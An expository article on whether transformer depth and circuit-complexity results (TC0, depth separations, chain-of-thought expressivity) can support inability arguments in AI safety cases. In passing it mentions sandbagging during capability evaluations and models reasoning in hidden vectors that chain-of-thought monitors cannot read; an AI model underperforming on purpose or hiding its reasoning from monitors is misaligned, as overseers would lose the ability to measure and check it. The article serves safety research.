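# Whether transformer depth gives predictable capability thresholds for safety cases

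## Circuits, transformers and what a safety case needs

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, one after the other, to produce a small piece of text. This limits how much step-by-step work it can do before writing anything, and theorists have proved a good deal about where that limit lies. The results look useful to evaluators, the people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities. If a model with a given number of layers provably cannot carry out some harmful task in one go, the argument that it is harmless no longer rests on tests alone. Whether layer depth (the number of layers a transformer applies in one run) can support such an argument depends on exactly what the theorems cover and what evidence a safety argument needs.

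### How a transformer computes

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes each layer as a function that takes *n* vectors and returns *n* vectors, where *n* is the number of tokens in the input, called the context length.

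A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer uses matrices learned in training to compute three new vectors from the vector at each position: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The relevance of position *j* to position *i* is the score *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position *i* receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The second part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the incoming vector.

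Besides depth, a transformer has width, which practitioners usually define as the length of its vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta multiply that length by the number of attention operations running side by side and by the bits of precision in each number. Under either definition, adding width lets the transformer do more work in parallel, while adding layers lets it take more steps in sequence.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into the next token. That completes one forward pass. The new token is added to the end of the input, and another pass begins.

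Within a pass, information travels in only one direction. In models that generate text, each position can draw on itself and earlier positions, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it. Suppose layer 50 of a 60-layer model computes an intermediate result at the 200th token. Layers 51 to 60 can use that result at that token and every later one, but layers 1 to 50 cannot use it at any token, however much text follows. The model can get around this by writing the result down, because a written token enters the next pass at the bottom, where every layer can use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough chain of serial steps in a transformer has to pass through written text at some point.

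If this model writes no tokens, its longest chain is 60 layers. After it writes ten tokens, the chain can be 660 layers, because eleven passes have run one after another. But each token carries little information between passes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector it came from held thousands of numbers.

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes before its answer and then reads back. Its no-CoT ability is what it can do when it must answer immediately. Researchers have also begun to measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a human can read.

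### Circuits and their classes

Theorists study this with tools from circuit complexity, a field decades older than the transformer. A Boolean circuit is a set of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT, and an answer comes out at the other end. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the computation takes if gates work in parallel whenever they can.

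Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for every input length *n* and a simple rule for generating them. They ask how size and depth grow with *n*. The classes that matter here all have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates can grow like *n*² or *n*³ but not like 2ⁿ, and they differ in depth and in the gates they permit.

| Class | Depth and gates | A small example |
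|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and NOT | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Majority: are most of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | Depth growing with the logarithm of *n*; gates with at most two inputs | Formula evaluation: the value of (1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0), and of longer formulas like it |
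| P | No limit on depth beyond the size; equivalently, whatever an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Given a drawing of any circuit and its input bits, find the output |

Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, shows how the first three classes differ. AC0 circuits cannot compute it for all *n*. Circuits with majority gates can compute it in a small number of levels that does not grow with the input length. With some constants wired in, a majority gate can test whether at least *k* of the bits are 1, and two such tests together establish whether exactly *k* are. The circuit does this for every odd *k* in parallel and joins the results with one OR. With two-input gates, the natural method is a tree that combines the bits in pairs with exclusive-or, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. An input of 1,024 bits takes ten levels, and each doubling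 of the input adds one more.

Each class in the table contains the one above it, but only the first step, from AC0 to TC0, has been proved to give a larger class. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is not even known whether TC0 equals P. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes another open problem, whether TC0 contains all the regular languages, as NC1 does. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can recognise.

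Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, transformers without a chain of thought can provably compute only functions in TC0. Concluding that they cannot evaluate long formulas also requires assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is believed but unproved.

### What an asymptotic result leaves open

A statement such as "parity is not in AC0" is asymptotic, meaning it concerns what happens as the input length *n* grows without bound. It means that for any family of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits without majority gates, there are infinitely many input lengths at which the circuit gets the parity of at least one input wrong. It does not specify how many inputs the circuit gets wrong, or the first length at which it fails, which might be 50 bits or 50 billion.

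A task's complexity class alone implies nothing about what a single model with a fixed context window can do. Real models have a maximum input length (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256k tokens as an example), and any task with a maximum input length is formally a finite table of questions and answers. AC0 contains every finite table, because a shallow circuit can store each row in its own group of gates. The circuit may need an enormous number of gates, but its size still counts as constant under the definition.

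The growth rates can also mislead at realistic sizes. The logarithm of 256,000 to base 2 is about 18. A task that needs logarithmic depth might then need some small multiple of 18 levels on the longest input the model accepts, and a 60-layer model isn't obviously short of that. (One layer is not one level of gates, so this is only a warning, and no estimate of what such a model can do.)

The complexity class assigned to a transformer also depends on the proof's idealisations. Proofs that place transformers in TC0 usually let the precision of each number grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision stays constant, as it does in real hardware, the same kind of transformer drops to AC0. Both are reasonable models of the same physical machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

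### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other dangerous industries adopted them, and AI developers have recently done the same. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

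The burden of proof lies with the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly otherwise. The safety objective in its sketch is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million.

A common layout for a safety case separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence supports it, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about hacking. Its top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper breaks this down into concrete scenarios, such as the system lifting a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding weaknesses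 in critical infrastructure. Since nobody can test that directly, the paper uses hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find as proxy tasks, and sets a pass mark. The evidence is the system's score, and the argument has to show that a system that fails the puzzles would also fail to help the non-expert.

This is an inability argument, which Goemans and colleagues define as the claim that the system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". In other safety arguments, the developer accepts that the system is capable of X but argues that safeguards would stop it or that it would reliably choose not to cause harm. An inability argument is the simplest of these to make, and Goemans and colleagues count mathematical proofs as evidence for it, so a theorem about depth could support one.

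Evidence from depth would also be unusual for AI. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases rely too much on tests of the finished product. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. The number of layers is such a decision. Developers fix it before training begins, and a model cannot fake it during a test. But Feakins and colleagues also criticize the hacking template for resting a claim directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A theorem about parity placed directly under a claim about cyberattacks would have the same gap.

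Inability arguments are getting harder to make for whole systems. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, observes that developers had mostly relied on them, but that Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun adding safeguards because their newer models might help with biological weapons. Schulz proposes keeping a smaller inability claim, that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and monitoring whatever the model writes there. A limit on depth might support this smaller claim.

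### Two claims about depth

A depth threshold can mean that a model with depth below *D* cannot do X, or that a model with depth *D* will be able to do X. People easily confuse these two claims.

In a circuit built from two-input gates of any kind, each level at most doubles the number of input bits that can affect the output, so the output of a circuit of depth 9 can depend on at most 2⁹ = 512 bits. Parity of 1,024 bits depends on all of them, so no circuit of depth 9 can compute it. This gives an exact, finite threshold below which the computation is impossible. At depth 10 the parity tree computes it, but nearly every other circuit of that depth computes something else, so someone still has to find the right wiring.

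A prediction that a transformer will gain an ability at depth *D* holds only if weights that perform the task exist at that depth and training finds them. A proof that such weights exist establishes only the first condition. It is also hard to prove that a transformer of a given depth cannot perform a task. The counting argument above fails because one attention layer already connects a position to every earlier token, so lower bounds require much harder methods.

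The two claims also serve different purposes. An inability argument needs the "cannot" claim, and if that claim is wrong, someone may deploy a dangerous model believing it is harmless. The "will be able to" claim helps people plan ahead, for instance by having safeguards ready before a deeper model arrives. If the ability doesn't appear on schedule, the result is mostly wasted caution. It is worse to conclude from a forecast of an ability at 100 layers that a model with 80 is safe, because the forecast doesn't rule out the ability appearing earlier.

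### Four requirements for a usable threshold

An evaluator who wants to put a depth threshold into a safety case needs it to meet four requirements.

1. It gives a finite number for a finite input. For a model with 60 layers and a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the evaluator should be able to read off how long a computation is out of reach. The two-input circuits above pass this test. A theorem that holds "for all sufficiently large *n*" doesn't, unless someone works out the constants.

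2. It holds for the trained model under good elicitation, which means a serious effort to bring out the best the model can do. Goemans and colleagues ask for repeated rounds of prompting, fine-tuning and added tools until the gains run out. They also consider sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. A "cannot" theorem that covers every possible setting of the weights passes without any such effort, which is probably the best thing about it. A measured threshold has to earn its pass, and tests without a chain of thought can go wrong in both directions. Schulz warns that a model may use its reply to the user as a scratchpad, so that the test overstates what it can do unaided. Or the tester may withhold filler tokens, extra tokens without content that still give the model more parallel computation, and so understate it.

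3. Its task resembles the hazard. Goemans and colleagues call a proxy task adequate when failure on it implies that the real scenario is of no concern. For depth, this means showing that the harmful act contains a serial computation as long as the one in the theorem, with no shortcut through memorised facts, parallel work or a rough answer that is good enough. Nobody commits a crime by computing parity. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe harms require extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open.

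4. Its assumptions can be checked on the deployed system. Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to specify the architecture and the conditions under which the argument holds, and to lapse once those conditions change. For a depth threshold the list includes the number of layers, the numerical precision, and above all the absence of any hidden route from later layers back to earlier ones. Korbak and colleagues already point to experimental designs that reason in continuous vectors without putting their thoughts into words. On such a system a count of the layers would understate how many serial steps it can take, and an outside evaluator who sees only the model's answers may have no way to find that out.

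## Depth separations for feedforward networks

Feedforward networks are the simplest place to look for a depth threshold. They have no attention, and their input is a list of numbers rather than a sequence of tokens. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The second part of a transformer layer is a small network of this general kind. Theorists have proved depth separations for feedforward networks by finding functions that a small deeper network can compute, but that a shallower one can compute only if it is very large, or not at all.

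### Counting the teeth of a sawtooth

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) bases its depth separation on the tent map, a function of one variable that rises linearly from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = ½, then falls linearly back to 0 at *x* = 1. Three ReLU neurons in two layers compute it: *f*(*x*) = σ(2σ(*x*) − 4σ(*x* − ½)), where σ is the ReLU.

Applying *f* to its own output gives two tents. As *x* goes from 0 to ½, *f*(*x*) rises from 0 to 1, so the graph of *f*(*f*(*x*)) forms a complete tent. As *x* goes from ½ to 1, *f*(*x*) falls back to 0, and the graph forms a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so after *k* applications there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ of them, made of 2ᵏ straight pieces, each with slope 2ᵏ or −2ᵏ. The network that computes this has 2*k* layers with at most two neurons in each.

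A shallower network needs more width to produce as many pieces, which is much less efficient. When a neuron sums *m* piecewise-linear functions from the previous layer, the sum can bend wherever any of them bends, so the number of pieces grows at most *m*-fold. The ReLU can then split each piece in two where it crosses zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the count by at most 2*m*, and a network with *l* layers of *m* neurons makes at most (2*m*)ˡ pieces. This bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

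Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, had already used this count to derive a lower bound on classification error. The proof uses 2ᵏ evenly spaced points labelled alternately 0 and 1, which the sawtooth fits perfectly. A function with too few pieces must give the same label to long runs of neighbouring points, and so gets at least a third of the points in each such run wrong. A network with *l* layers and at most 2^((*k*−3)/*l* − 1) neurons per layer therefore misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

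For *k* = 63, the deep network has 126 layers of two neurons and makes no mistakes. The formula gives these limits for shallower ones:

| Layers | Neurons per layer at which the network still gets a sixth of the points wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 536,870,912 |
| 3 | 524,288 |
| 6 | 512 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 4 |

A two-layer network needs more than half a billion neurons. With 20 layers, the theorem rules out only networks with at most four neurons per layer, so most of the deeper network's advantage disappears long before the shallower network matches its depth.

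The 2016 theorem is more general, covering inputs of any dimension and several other kinds of neuron, and it measures average error. It compares networks of at most *k* layers and 2ᵏ neurons with a network of 2*k*³ + 8 layers. For *k* = 60 the deeper network has 432,008 layers, so the true threshold could be anywhere from 61 to 432,008 layers.

The construction is also delicate. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage disappears if networks are measured by the size of their weights instead of the number of their neurons. If the tent is only half as high, composing it with itself gives back the same single tent, however many layers there are. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) similarly shows that a slight change in parameters can turn a highly oscillating composition into one that oscillates much less. Telgarsky also proved that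 deep networks fit few labellings of this complexity. On a set of roughly *k*⁹ points with random labels, the networks with about *k*³ layers usually also misclassify at least a quarter of the points.

### Two layers against three

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a network with one fewer layer can need exponentially more width to approximate the same function. They count the output neuron as a layer, so their two-layer network has a single layer of nonlinear neurons. For every large enough input dimension *d*, they construct a function that a three-layer network computes with a width that grows like *d*^4.75. Any two-layer network approximating this function has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially with *d*. This holds for two-layer networks with weights of any size.

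Their function is approximately radial: its value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network suits such a function because the first layer can approximate the square of each coordinate, and the second can add the squares and apply a function of the total. In a two-layer network, each neuron's output varies along only one direction of the input. A rapidly varying radial function changes along every direction, so the number of neurons needed to approximate it grows exponentially with the dimension.

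This function is much less steep than the sawtooth, since its slope grows only polynomially with *d*. But Eldan and Shamir prove only that suitable constants exist, so their theorem doesn't give the width that a two-layer network needs at *d* = 1,000.

Lower bounds for Boolean circuits do not always carry over to neural networks. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, but a two-layer network can compute it with only about *d* neurons. The network sums the *d* bits and applies a zigzag function that alternates between the two answers each time the sum increases by one.

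### The barrier above depth four

By 2020 nobody had separated any two constant depths beyond two and three, such as four and five layers or 60 and 61. In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) use threshold circuits to explain why such separations are hard to prove. Threshold circuits are networks in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Those with constant depth and polynomial size compute exactly the functions in TC0.

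Suppose polynomially wide ReLU networks cannot approximate some function at depth *k*, with *k* at least 4, but can approximate it at a larger constant depth *k*′. Vardi and Shamir prove that there is then a function that polynomial-size threshold circuits cannot compute at depth *k* − 2 but can compute at depth 3*k*′ + 1.

The proof converts the deeper network into one whose layers between the first and last form a threshold circuit. The deeper network may have enormous weights, but one can round its inputs and weights to numbers with polynomially many bits and do all its arithmetic on those bits. Threshold circuits can multiply two binary numbers in three layers and add a long list of them in two. If a threshold circuit of depth *k* − 2 could compute the same function as this middle part, putting the outer layers back would give a depth-*k* network for the original function, which contradicts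 the assumption.

So a separation at *k* = 4 or *k* = 5 would settle an old open question about threshold circuits of depth 2 or 3. From *k* = 6, the "natural proofs" barrier is a further obstacle. Known lower-bound proofs rely on a property that is easy to test, that most functions have, and that functions with small circuits lack. Razborov and Rudich showed in 1997 that such proofs fail against any circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute a candidate pseudorandom function. The barrier remains even if the networks' weights are limited to polynomial size.

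Telgarsky's result avoids the barrier because the deep network's depth grows without bound and the inputs are real numbers with exponentially fine detail. A language model's input tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and have no such detail. The barrier applies to plain ReLU networks and a broad class of functions and input distributions, so it doesn't settle what theorists can prove about multi-layer transformers.

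### Whether training finds the deep solution

All these results concern what a network can represent with ideal weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Telgarsky's theorem as a statement about approximation, not optimization. Developers instead get their weights by gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

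Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied depth separation with the Cantor set, formed by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for *n* rounds. The task is to decide whether a point lies in what remains. A narrow network of depth 2*n* + 1 classifies every point correctly by folding the pieces on top of one another, while a shallow network needs width exponential in *n*.

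A shallow network's best possible approximation depends on where the negative examples lie. If many of them fall in the wide gaps from the first rounds, the network can classify those correctly and miss only the fine detail. If they all fall in the tiny gaps from the last round, it does no better than guessing.

Gradient descent also fails to train the deep network in that second case. At random initialisation, each neuron bends the network's output at only a few places. The remaining pieces of the Cantor set are so short that, with high probability, no bend falls inside any of them once *n* is large enough compared with the logarithm of the network's size. The output is then a straight line across each piece, so the contributions of positive and negative examples cancel and the gradient is zero. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture more generally that gradient descent on a deep network will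 fail if shallow networks stay exponentially close to chance. They advise taking any depth separation that doesn't account for training "with a grain of salt".

The experiments fit the theory. They used networks trained on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, deeper networks did better, and a wide five-layer network came close to zero error. When more of the negative examples were at the fine levels, accuracy fell sharply. On the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, the placement of the negative examples made no difference once the network was wide enough.

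*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves part of the conjecture. A class of networks weakly approximates a function if it beats the trivial predictor by at least one over some polynomial. If three-layer networks of a certain superpolynomial width cannot weakly approximate a target, then a polynomial number of gradient descent steps on a deep network barely reduces the loss. This is because each component of the gradient measures how strongly the target correlates with some smooth function, and wide three-layer networks can approximate any such function. If the target correlates with none of them, the gradient contains almost no information about it. The sawtooth, rounded to two labels, is one such target, so gradient descent cannot learn it even on a network deep enough to represent it exactly.

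The theorem comes with several conditions:

- The number of inputs stays fixed while the target gets more complicated. The targets it covers have extremely steep slopes, and Malach and colleagues trace the failure to that steepness.
- The deep network starts from a well-behaved random initialisation and uses smooth neurons. The proof does not yet cover ReLU neurons there.
- Each step uses the exact gradient over the whole distribution. Real training estimates it from small batches, and Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that training on one example at a time can, with a suitable network, imitate any efficient learning algorithm. A general hardness proof for that case would need unproved assumptions from cryptography.

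The theorem also doesn't cover Eldan and Shamir's function, because two-layer networks seem able to approximate it weakly. In 2021, it was still an open question whether a network could be trained to learn the function to high accuracy.

Some functions are hard to learn for reasons other than depth. Malach and colleagues also consider statistical query algorithms, which see averages over the data instead of single examples. No efficient algorithm of this kind learns parity over an unknown subset of the bits, although a two-layer network can represent every such parity. Malach and colleagues prove that, for a known input distribution, these algorithms can weakly learn a class of functions exactly when a linear method on a polynomial number of fixed features can weakly approximate it. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) shows that, when the distribution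 can be anything, the number of fixed features a linear method would need does not in general limit what gradient training can learn, because one gradient step can produce better features.

### A deep function that training can learn

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee published a positive result in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*. They describe functions that networks of logarithmic depth provably learn but a class of constant-depth networks cannot approximate. One such function takes 1,024 inputs, each 1 or −1, and is a weighted sum of ten levels. The first level is the sum of the products of 512 pairs of inputs, the second is the sum of 256 products of four inputs, and the tenth is the product of all 1,024. Each level accounts for a tenth of the function's variance. The deep network first finds the pairs, then multiplies their products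 to get the products of four, and continues this way up to the tenth level.

This agrees with the earlier theorems. A small shallow network can capture the pairs, and training can start from that tenth of the variance. However, the training method is unusual because it fits one layer at a time and one weight at a time on ready-made product features. Ren and colleagues leave ordinary end-to-end training for future work.

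Their lower bound also relies heavily on limiting the size of the weights. Without that limit, the zigzag trick for parity lets a two-layer ReLU network with about 10,000 neurons compute the 1,024-input example exactly. Even with the limit, the proof applies only when *d* is extremely large. It shows that a shallow network behaves like a polynomial of degree well below √*d*. For two nonlinear layers, with every other constant set to 1, the bound on that degree is (log *d*)⁶⁰, which doesn't drop below √*d* until *d* is around 10³⁴⁸.

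### Consequences for the two claims about depth

Telgarsky's piece count has the right form to support a claim that a model below depth *D* cannot do a task, because it gives a finite number and holds for every setting of the weights. But for a ReLU network with 60 layers of 10,000 neurons, the 2015 formula guarantees errors only once *k* reaches 861, on points that need 861 binary digits to tell apart. Numbers inside a real network usually have 16 or 32 binary digits, and no plausible hazard depends on such a fine distinction. Vardi and Shamir's barrier makes it unlikely that anyone will soon prove a separation between plain ReLU networks of 60 and 61 layers that avoids this problem.

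The theorems of Malach and colleagues are a weak basis for a developer to argue that a network could represent a harmful function but would never learn it in training. The theorems assume random initial weights, but fine-tuning, which is part of good elicitation, starts from weights that already encode a great deal.

The sharper the proposed threshold at depth *D*, the less plausible it is that a model will gain the ability at that depth. If every shallower network performs at chance and only a network of depth *D* can succeed, gradient descent will probably fail at depth *D* as well, at least in the settings that Malach and colleagues analyse. The deep functions that training does learn tend to be ones that shallower networks already get partly right. The ability is therefore likely to build up over a range of depths, and a model below the supposed threshold may already be good enough to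 do harm. The ability can still look sudden in tests, because weak approximation requires only an edge of one over a polynomial, which may be too small to measure in shallower models.

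## Proofs about transformers of fixed depth

For transformers, theorists have mostly proved upper bounds. They show that everything a transformer can compute lies inside some circuit class, rather than finding one function that a shallow network cannot compute. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the standard result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one forward pass, computes only functions in TC0, whatever its weights.

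### From a transformer to a threshold circuit

The proof assumes log precision, so the number of bits stored at each position grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*. A vector that fits into *c* log *n* bits can take at most *n*ᶜ values, so any function of it, however complicated, can be written as a table with at most *n*ᶜ rows. A circuit of depth 3 can implement this table. NOT gates negate the input bits, one AND gate per row detects that row's input, and one OR gate per output bit combines the AND gates for the rows where that bit is 1. With 1,024 tokens and *c* = 2, each vector has 20 bits and the table has about a million rows.

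Merrill and Sabharwal build a whole transformer layer out of such tables and circuits that add *n* numbers. If an adding circuit has depth *a*, one layer works as follows:

1. Tables turn every pair of vectors into an attention weight that still has to be normalised. All the pairs run in parallel, so this takes 3 levels.
2. Adding circuits total the weights for each position, which gives the denominator of the softmax. This takes *a* levels.
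3. Tables divide each weight by the total and multiply the result by the vector it belongs to, in 3 levels.
4. Adding circuits sum the weighted vectors, in another *a* levels.
5. Tables apply the feedforward network and add the incoming vector, in 3 levels.

Only the additions need majority gates. The numbers are floating-point, so the circuit first converts each one into an integer. The exponent is short enough that the integer has only polynomially many bits. Threshold circuits can add *n* such integers exactly in a fixed number of levels. The circuit then truncates the total to *c* log *n* bits.

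A layer therefore takes 9 + 2*a* levels. Computing the initial vectors takes 3 more, so a transformer with *d* layers becomes a circuit with 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d* levels. If *a* were 8, a 60-layer model would become a circuit with 1,503 levels. A longer prompt adds gates side by side and rows to the tables, but it adds no levels, because the number of layers stays the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a partial converse. With hand-set weights and an idealised form of attention, 2*d* layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth *d* written in the prompt. For example, a 60-layer transformer can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth 30 that fits in the prompt. This makes a single pass very powerful, since the natural-proofs barrier already stops known methods from proving limits on threshold circuits of depth 4.

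The limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers quick to train. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have a similar limit. If they are right, a developer who switched architectures to avoid the limit would also give up some training speed.

### The word problem of A5

Being in TC0 is a limitation only if interesting problems lie outside it. The usual candidate is the word problem of A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce). The input is a sequence of *n* of these permutations, and the task is to find their product. This is like a shell game with five cups in which the player has to report where every cup ends up after a series of rearrangements.

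Following the cups move by move takes *n* − 1 multiplications in a row. A tree of pairwise products, like the one for parity, handles 1,024 moves in ten rounds. Each multiplication is a lookup in a 60 × 60 table, which a small circuit of two-input gates can do. The whole computation is therefore in NC1.

Some groups have a shortcut that needs only a constant number of levels. If the elements are numbers and the operation is addition modulo 60, the order doesn't matter, and a circuit with majority gates can count how often each number occurs. A similar but more elaborate method works for every solvable group, which is roughly a group built up from commutative pieces. A5 is the smallest group that isn't solvable.

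Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of A5 lies in TC0 exactly when TC0 equals NC1, so A5 allows no such shortcut unless every problem in NC1 has one. His proof rewrites any NC1 circuit as a sequence of permutations. It encodes "*x* AND *y*" as the product *aba*⁻¹*b*⁻¹, where *a* encodes *x* and *b* encodes *y*. This product is the identity if either *a* or *b* is. In a solvable group, nesting these products deeply enough always gives the identity, but in A5 they can differ from the identity at any depth.

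If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, then every log-precision transformer of fixed depth gets some A5 sequence wrong at infinitely many lengths. But nobody has ruled out that they are equal, and in that case the argument establishes no limit. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) proves a limit that doesn't depend on whether the classes differ, but only for monotone threshold circuits, which have no negations or negative weights. For these circuits, computing the same function with one fewer level can require an exponentially larger circuit. Transformers use negative weights, so the result doesn't apply to them.

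Some other limits need only the weaker assumption that TC0 is smaller than P. This would follow if TC0 is smaller than NC1, but it could be true even if TC0 equals NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations, a form of logical inference called Horn satisfiability, and testing whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given sentence. Under this assumption, log-precision transformers cannot do these perfectly at every input length.

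### How the bound moves with its assumptions

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves a limit without relying on a conjecture. It studies hard attention, where each position reads only the position with the highest score. The proof fixes a small number of input bits so that they attract the attention of the first layer, then does the same for the later layers, until the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity of the input but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer cannot compute parity. It also can't check whether two kinds of brackets are correctly nested. Hahn's argument doesn't cover real models, because they use softmax attention, which averages over many positions and so can count.

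With softmax attention, the complexity class of the functions a fixed-depth transformer can compute depends on its numerical precision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the number of bits per value stays constant, such a transformer computes only functions in AC0. Flipping one bit changes an average over *n* positions by only 1/*n*, which is too small to represent at constant precision once *n* is large. These transformers therefore cannot compute parity or solve the A5 word problem at every length, and neither result depends on an unproven conjecture.

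The upper bound also holds beyond log precision. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that softmax transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits grows polynomially in *n*.

Filler tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel. Attention compares every pair of positions, so the work one layer does grows roughly with the square of the input length *n*, while a TC0 circuit may have *n*³ gates or more. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), London and Kanade overcome this limit by using filler tokens to represent a circuit's gates and connections. One attention layer fetches the values a gate needs, and the next averages them so that the network can compare the average with the gate's threshold. With polynomially many filler tokens and log precision, transformers of fixed depth can compute everything in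 TC0 but nothing outside it.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, show that this picture is fairly robust. With enough filler tokens, fixed-depth transformers match AC0 exactly if their precision is constant and TC0 exactly if it grows. This holds for both softmax attention and a form of hard attention that averages over ties, and for both narrow and wide models. The only condition is that width times precision grows at least as fast as log *n*, because a position needs that many bits to store its own address. Expressive power depends on depth and precision, and it increases if the number of times the model applies its layers grows with the input length.

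The theorems also differ in uniformity, that is, in whether one simple algorithm generates the circuits for every input length. If each length can have an unrelated circuit, the family can solve problems that no computer can. For example, the circuit for length *n* could have the answer to "does the *n*th program ever halt?" wired in. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl et al., 2023) recounts how theorists tightened the TC0 bound from non-uniform circuits to circuits that a program with logarithmic memory can generate, and then to an even stricter form of uniformity.

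The most strictly uniform version of TC0 gives a limit for softmax transformers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The limit concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is computed by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for all possible choices. Merrill and Sabharwal note that Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside this class. Their paper *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that log-precision transformers are inside it. Together, these results mean that no log-precision transformer computes the permanent for tables of every size. But a safety case is unlikely to need the permanent, and even this result doesn't specify the table size at which a transformer first fails.

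Svete and colleagues prove their equivalence for transformers whose weights can change with the input length, as long as a simple algorithm generates them. They leave open whether softmax transformers with a single set of weights are equally powerful. This limits how far the result applies to deployed models, which have one set of weights.

### Why written reasoning lifts the limit

The TC0 bound no longer applies once a model reads back what it has written, because each new token adds another forward pass. A chain of thought makes the A5 word problem easy. The model writes the running product after each move, so each step only has to look up one entry in the 60 × 60 table, and a sequence of *n* moves takes *n* written tokens.

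The same idea works for any circuit. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate a circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, even with constant precision. The transformer can go through the gates in order, look up each gate's inputs in its earlier text, and write down the result. The circuit's depth no longer matters because the transformer writes one token for every gate.

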